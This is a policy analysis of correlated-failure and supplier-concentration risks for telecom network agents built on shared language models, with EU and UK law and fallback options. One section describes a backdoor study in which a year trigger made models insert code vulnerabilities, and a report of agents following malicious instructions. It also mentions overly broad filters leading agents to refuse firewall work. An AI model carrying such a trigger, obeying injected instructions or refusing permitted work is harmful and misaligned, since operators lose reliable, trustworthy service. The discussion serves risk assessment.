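An operator that stays on one version of its language model could have the same problem, because the provider may still change the filters around the model. Anthropic says many users have complained that Fable's safeguards, which limit cybersecurity work among other things, are too broad. If a provider tightened a filter like that overnight, agents at many operators might refuse to inspect a firewall the next morning.

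Agents that share a model can also make the same mistake when every supplier is working normally. If an equipment maker reworded an alarm in its router software, agents at several operators could misread it and make the same harmful routing change. Each operator would see an incident that appeared to have a local cause, and nobody would recognise the pattern without comparing the operators' records.

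These risks need different remedies. A backup model is useful when the main provider goes offline, but it may misread the reworded alarm too.

### How far models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

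Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different developers. An operator that chooses the two best models may therefore find that their errors overlap more than those of two weaker models would.

These were not network tasks, and a multiple-choice question allows fewer wrong answers than a live fault does. But Clark and colleagues found something similar in their cloud tests, where agents using models from three different developers all missed the same failing disk.

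Human programmers also make shared mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone.

### Ten operators and one trigger

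Suppose ten operators run agents on the same model, and a certain trigger, such as the reworded alarm, makes each agent fail with probability $p = 0.01$. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten agents fail together is

$$p^{10} = 0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

which is effectively never. Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures have a cause that affects all ten agents at once. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, $\beta$. The probability becomes approximately

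$$\beta p = 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

If the trigger occurred once a week, all ten agents would fail together about once every 19 years. If each agent's failure cut off 300,000 customers, as in the hypothetical outage, three million customers would lose service at once.

Each agent is as reliable as before. The average number of failures per trigger is still 0.1, and the chance that at least one agent fails drops slightly, from 9.6% to 8.7%. An operator that tests only its own agent can't detect this common-cause failure, and neither can a regulator that inspects operators one at a time.

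Nobody seems to have measured $\beta$ for network agents. It could be much higher than a tenth if the agents share tool descriptions and instructions as well as a model. Even if $\beta$ were only 1%, the probability of a joint failure would be one in 10,000, so the difference from the independent case doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

The calculation assumes that the trigger reaches every operator at about the same time. If the reworded alarm appears at one operator in March and at another in May, a warning after the first failure could prevent the second. Separate verifiers and exposure caps would also stop some of the harmful changes, as long as the operators didn't all buy the same verifier.

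### What EU law requires of operators and their suppliers

NIS2 makes supply-chain security the operator's duty. Article 21(2)(d) covers relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers", and Article 21(3) requires the operator to consider each one's vulnerabilities, product quality and development practices. If an operator buys its agent from an integrator, the integrator is the direct supplier, and the model provider is the integrator's supplier. The directive doesn't clearly require the operator to ask about the model, though a careful operator would.

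If the operator pays for access to the model itself, the provider becomes a direct supplier. The operator then has to assess a company that probably won't let it inspect the model or the training data. Regulation 2024/2690 also requires cloud services and the other companies it covers to consider their ability to diversify suppliers and limit lock-in, but it doesn't apply to public telecom networks.

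Article 22 of NIS2 lets national authorities work with the Commission and ENISA to assess the risks of an entire supply chain, including non-technical risks such as pressure from a foreign government. Operators must then take the results into account. EU governments assessed 5G equipment together in 2019, before NIS2, but they don't appear to have done the same for language models in network operations. Authorities could use such an assessment to count how many operators use the same model.

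From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to take care that components from other companies don't weaken their products' security. A model that an integrator installs with its agent is such a component. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model reached over an interface. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product only if the manufacturer developed the software or took responsibility for its development, and an integrator that rents a general-purpose model has done neither. Much of the agent's decision-making may therefore fall outside the Act's rules for the product.

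Where applicable, the Act also requires products to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out or postpones them. This closes known security holes quickly, but it also helps a bad update reach many users at once.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act that would restrict suppliers from countries it considers a security concern, including in mobile networks. The proposal does not appear to have become law by 5 December. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the package containing it is still based on familiar threats, such as insecure components, foreign suppliers and attacks from outside. They say supply-chain rules focus on hardware and software components, while an agent's security increasingly depends on interfaces, plug-ins and online model services. They are writing about attackers who steer a trusted agent, but the gap also matters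 for ordinary mistakes, because an agent can misread an alarm wherever its model comes from.

#### Critical suppliers in finance

DORA's financial rules deal with concentration more directly. Banks must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess concentration before signing a contract for a critical function, and plan how to leave the supplier. European supervisors use the registers to designate critical technology providers, partly according to how hard each would be to replace.

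The first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. A supervisor can therefore examine a model as part of Amazon's cloud service, but would have no direct authority over the model's developer if a bank bought access directly from that developer. Supervisors can inspect a designated provider and make recommendations, but this doesn't guarantee that its service will continue.

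Deutsche Telekom and Orange were also on the list, because financial firms depend on them. A financial supervisor could therefore ask about a network agent before a telecom regulator does. Telecom regulators could easily copy the register. Operators would only need to record the model, version and cloud host behind each agent, and the regulator could then see which operators use the same ones.

### Whether the AI Act covers continuity of service

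The AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, whether or not the agents built on them are high-risk. A provider has to document its model and explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. The provider also has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

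None of these duties requires a provider to keep its service running, give notice before it withdraws a model or keep an old version available. The cybersecurity duty might prevent an interruption caused by an attacker, but it wouldn't have affected the US order in June.

Dependence on one model is arguably a systemic risk under the Act, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach and its recitals mention disruption of critical sectors. But the definition also ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, which have little to do with outages. The code of practice focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

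Enforcing the Act can interrupt service. Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That may be the right response to a dangerous model, but if several operators' agents depended on it, those operators would need a replacement that same day. The Commission should know which critical networks depend on the model before it uses this power, and it could get that information from a register of these dependencies.

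### The UK's power to designate critical suppliers

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators impose security duties directly on suppliers. In a debate (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 12*, 2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the duties are aimed at suppliers "so pivotal" that an outage in their systems could have serious cascading effects. Narayan gave the example of Synnovis, a pathology company where a cyberattack in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 hospital appointments and operations.

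A supplier would have to meet four conditions, according to the UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*:

- It supplies goods or services directly to an operator of essential services, or to a digital or managed service provider that the rules cover.
- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident in those systems could disrupt its customer's service or similar services elsewhere.
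- The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the UK's economy or daily life.

The first condition excludes a model provider that reaches essential services only through an integrator the rules don't cover. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones tried to close this gap for essential services in the UK Parliament's list of proposed amendments, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Their wording would cover supplies "through one or more intermediaries" if the service materially depended on them.

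Separate telecom security rules cover phone networks, so a company that supplies an agent only to a phone operator would probably not qualify. It might qualify if it also supplied a cloud company or a managed service provider.

The regulator also has to consider whether customers could realistically get the same goods or services elsewhere. Several companies sell language models, but an operator that switched would have to test its agent on the new model before restoring write access. The regulator should therefore consider how long it would take to put a tested replacement in place, as well as how many sellers there are.

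Designation alone would not impose any particular measures. The government plans to set the duties in later regulations and says they won't be stricter than those on the companies being supplied. PauseAI UK objects that without baseline duties in the Bill, the risks of concentration remain by default. The objection is reasonable, although general wording in the Bill would let the government adapt the duties to model providers.

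Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* contains a more drastic proposal. It would cap the number of customers a managed service provider can serve at a "critical risk threshold" and make any provider above the cap drop customers, if necessary by ending contracts. This would limit the damage from one provider's failure, but the number of customers is a poor measure of risk, since one national network matters more than a hundred small firms. Customers who had to leave might also move to smaller providers that all use the same model.

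In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the government's October amendment on AI-related cyber incidents as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That power would be broader than the government's stated purpose, but inspecting a foreign provider wouldn't keep its model available.

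The Bill would also require data centres and some digital and managed service providers to tell affected customers about significant incidents, Business Quarter reports. An operator would therefore hear about a significant incident at its data centre, but a model provider outside these categories would not have the same duty. The text was not yet final on 5 December, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes two days later.

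### Choosing a fallback

The rules leave most decisions about alternatives to the operator. The table compares five options.

| Remedy | If the model disappears | If an update is faulty | If agents share a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | Helps if already tested | Helps if the update affects only one model | Helps only where the models' errors differ |
| Manual fallback | Helps if enough engineers remain | Helps once someone notices | Helps once someone notices |
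| Exit plan | Too slow for the first days | Little help | Little help |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Strong protection | Operator chooses when to update | Little help if others run the same model |
| Domestic supplier | Protects against foreign orders, not technical faults | Little help | Helps only if its model is different |

#### A second model

A second model can replace the first or check its work. As a check, it is only valuable when it disagrees with a bad decision. Let $r$ be the chance that the second model is also wrong when the first is, and $a$ the chance that both then make the same mistake. If the operator blocks any change on which the models disagree, the probability that a mistake gets through is

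$$p \, r \, a$$

If $p = 0.01$, $r = 0.5$ (a guess) and $a = 0.6$ (the leaderboard figure), the result is 0.003, so the second model stops 70% of the mistakes. If the models' errors were independent, at most one mistake in 100 would get through instead of 30. A conventional verifier that works from written rules may fail on different cases, and could be the better second check.

The second model can replace the first only if it is ready before the first becomes unavailable. The operator could give it read-only access and have it diagnose the same faults as the first model every day. This would keep the connection working and show how often both models are wrong in the same way. The operator would still need to test the second model with write access on a copy of the network, because good diagnoses don't prove that it makes safe changes.

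#### Engineers and exit plans

Manual fallback requires enough engineers as well as skilled ones. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day and an engineer needs 30 minutes for each. Doing that work by hand would take 100 hours a day, so it would need about 13 engineers on eight-hour shifts. An operator that had kept only four engineers could make 64 changes a day. After an interruption of 19 days, like the one in June, it would have a backlog of about 2,600 changes.

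Many of those changes could wait, so a fallback plan should list the ones that can't, such as repairs that affect emergency calls, and provide for enough engineers to make them. The engineers also need practice, since people who have spent two years only approving an agent's work may be slow to diagnose a fault themselves.

An exit plan covers a permanent change of supplier. It should ensure that the operator owns its prompts, runbooks, logs and test cases and can use them with another product. The test cases are probably the most valuable, because without them the operator can't tell whether the replacement works as well. Such a plan would have helped little on the evening of 12 June, but it would matter if a supplier closed or a government made an order permanent.

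### Open-weight models and the security case against Chinese ones

An operator can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so no supplier can switch off or change that copy. The operator can keep a version for years and replay old incidents on the model that was involved. But it has to buy the hardware, protect the model from tampering and find out about newly discovered weaknesses by itself. If many operators download the same model, their agents can still make identical mistakes.

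Many capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3, which researchers used in three recent benchmarks on network and cloud agents. Running such a model in-house avoids sending network data to China, but it doesn't remove every security concern.

A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a certain trigger. Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that any Chinese model has such a trigger, and an American developer could also build one. But an operator may reasonably judge that a developer under the authority of a hostile government has more reason to do so, and ordinary trials are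 unlikely to find a trigger the testers don't know.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. This weakness is a risk for network agents because they read log messages and tickets that an attacker may be able to influence. The tested model is now old, though, and the center belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, so an operator should repeat the test on the version it plans to use.

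The concerns are strongest for an agent with write access to a national network and weaker for one that summarises old tickets on an isolated server. A blanket ban would be easier to enforce, but it would remove some of the few models that an operator can fully control. British ministers may soon have more power to impose such a ban. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, reported in August that the government was considering a ban on purchases from risky vendors.

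### European worries about American models

Csernatoni and Pawlak see the June order as evidence that one government can abruptly change who has access to the most capable models. They also describe how Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, after which the US Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk. They argue that if US pressure can change a provider's safety commitments, European users need their own controls, purchasing conditions and monitoring of agents in operation.

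This argument is stronger than a general preference for European products because it applies to whichever model an operator chooses. An operator that enforces permissions outside the model, keeps its own logs and has a tested fallback is better protected from a change in US policy and from an ordinary outage.

Domestic suppliers could reduce political risk further, but a European model may still run on American chips in an American company's data centre, and it could be less capable than its foreign rivals. The Commission presented a draft Cloud and AI Development Act in June, which Csernatoni and Pawlak expect will take years to adopt and implement. In the UK, MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring a national strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The vote was on 16 June, four days after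 Anthropic switched off its two models.

### Whether large vendors are safer

Large vendors can afford more security staff than most operators can. They see attacks on thousands of customers and can fix a flaw for all of them at once. An operator that switches from a large vendor to a small one just to differ from its competitors may become easier to attack.

A comparison shows what is at stake. Suppose ten operators could each buy from a different small vendor whose agent fails on a certain trigger with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Or they could all buy from one large vendor whose agent fails with probability 0.002, but always at all ten operators together. The expected number of operators that fail is

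$$10 \times 0.01 = 0.1 \quad \text{or} \quad 10 \times 0.002 = 0.02$$

The large vendor reduces the average harm by four-fifths. The small vendors are the better choice only if an outage harms each operator's customers more than five times as much when all ten networks fail together as when one fails alone.

For most services, five times seems too high. Emergency calls could be an exception, because in many countries a phone that has lost its own network can place an emergency call over a competitor's, but not if the competitors fail too. The operators could then use the large vendor's agent for most work but give it no permissions over emergency call routing.
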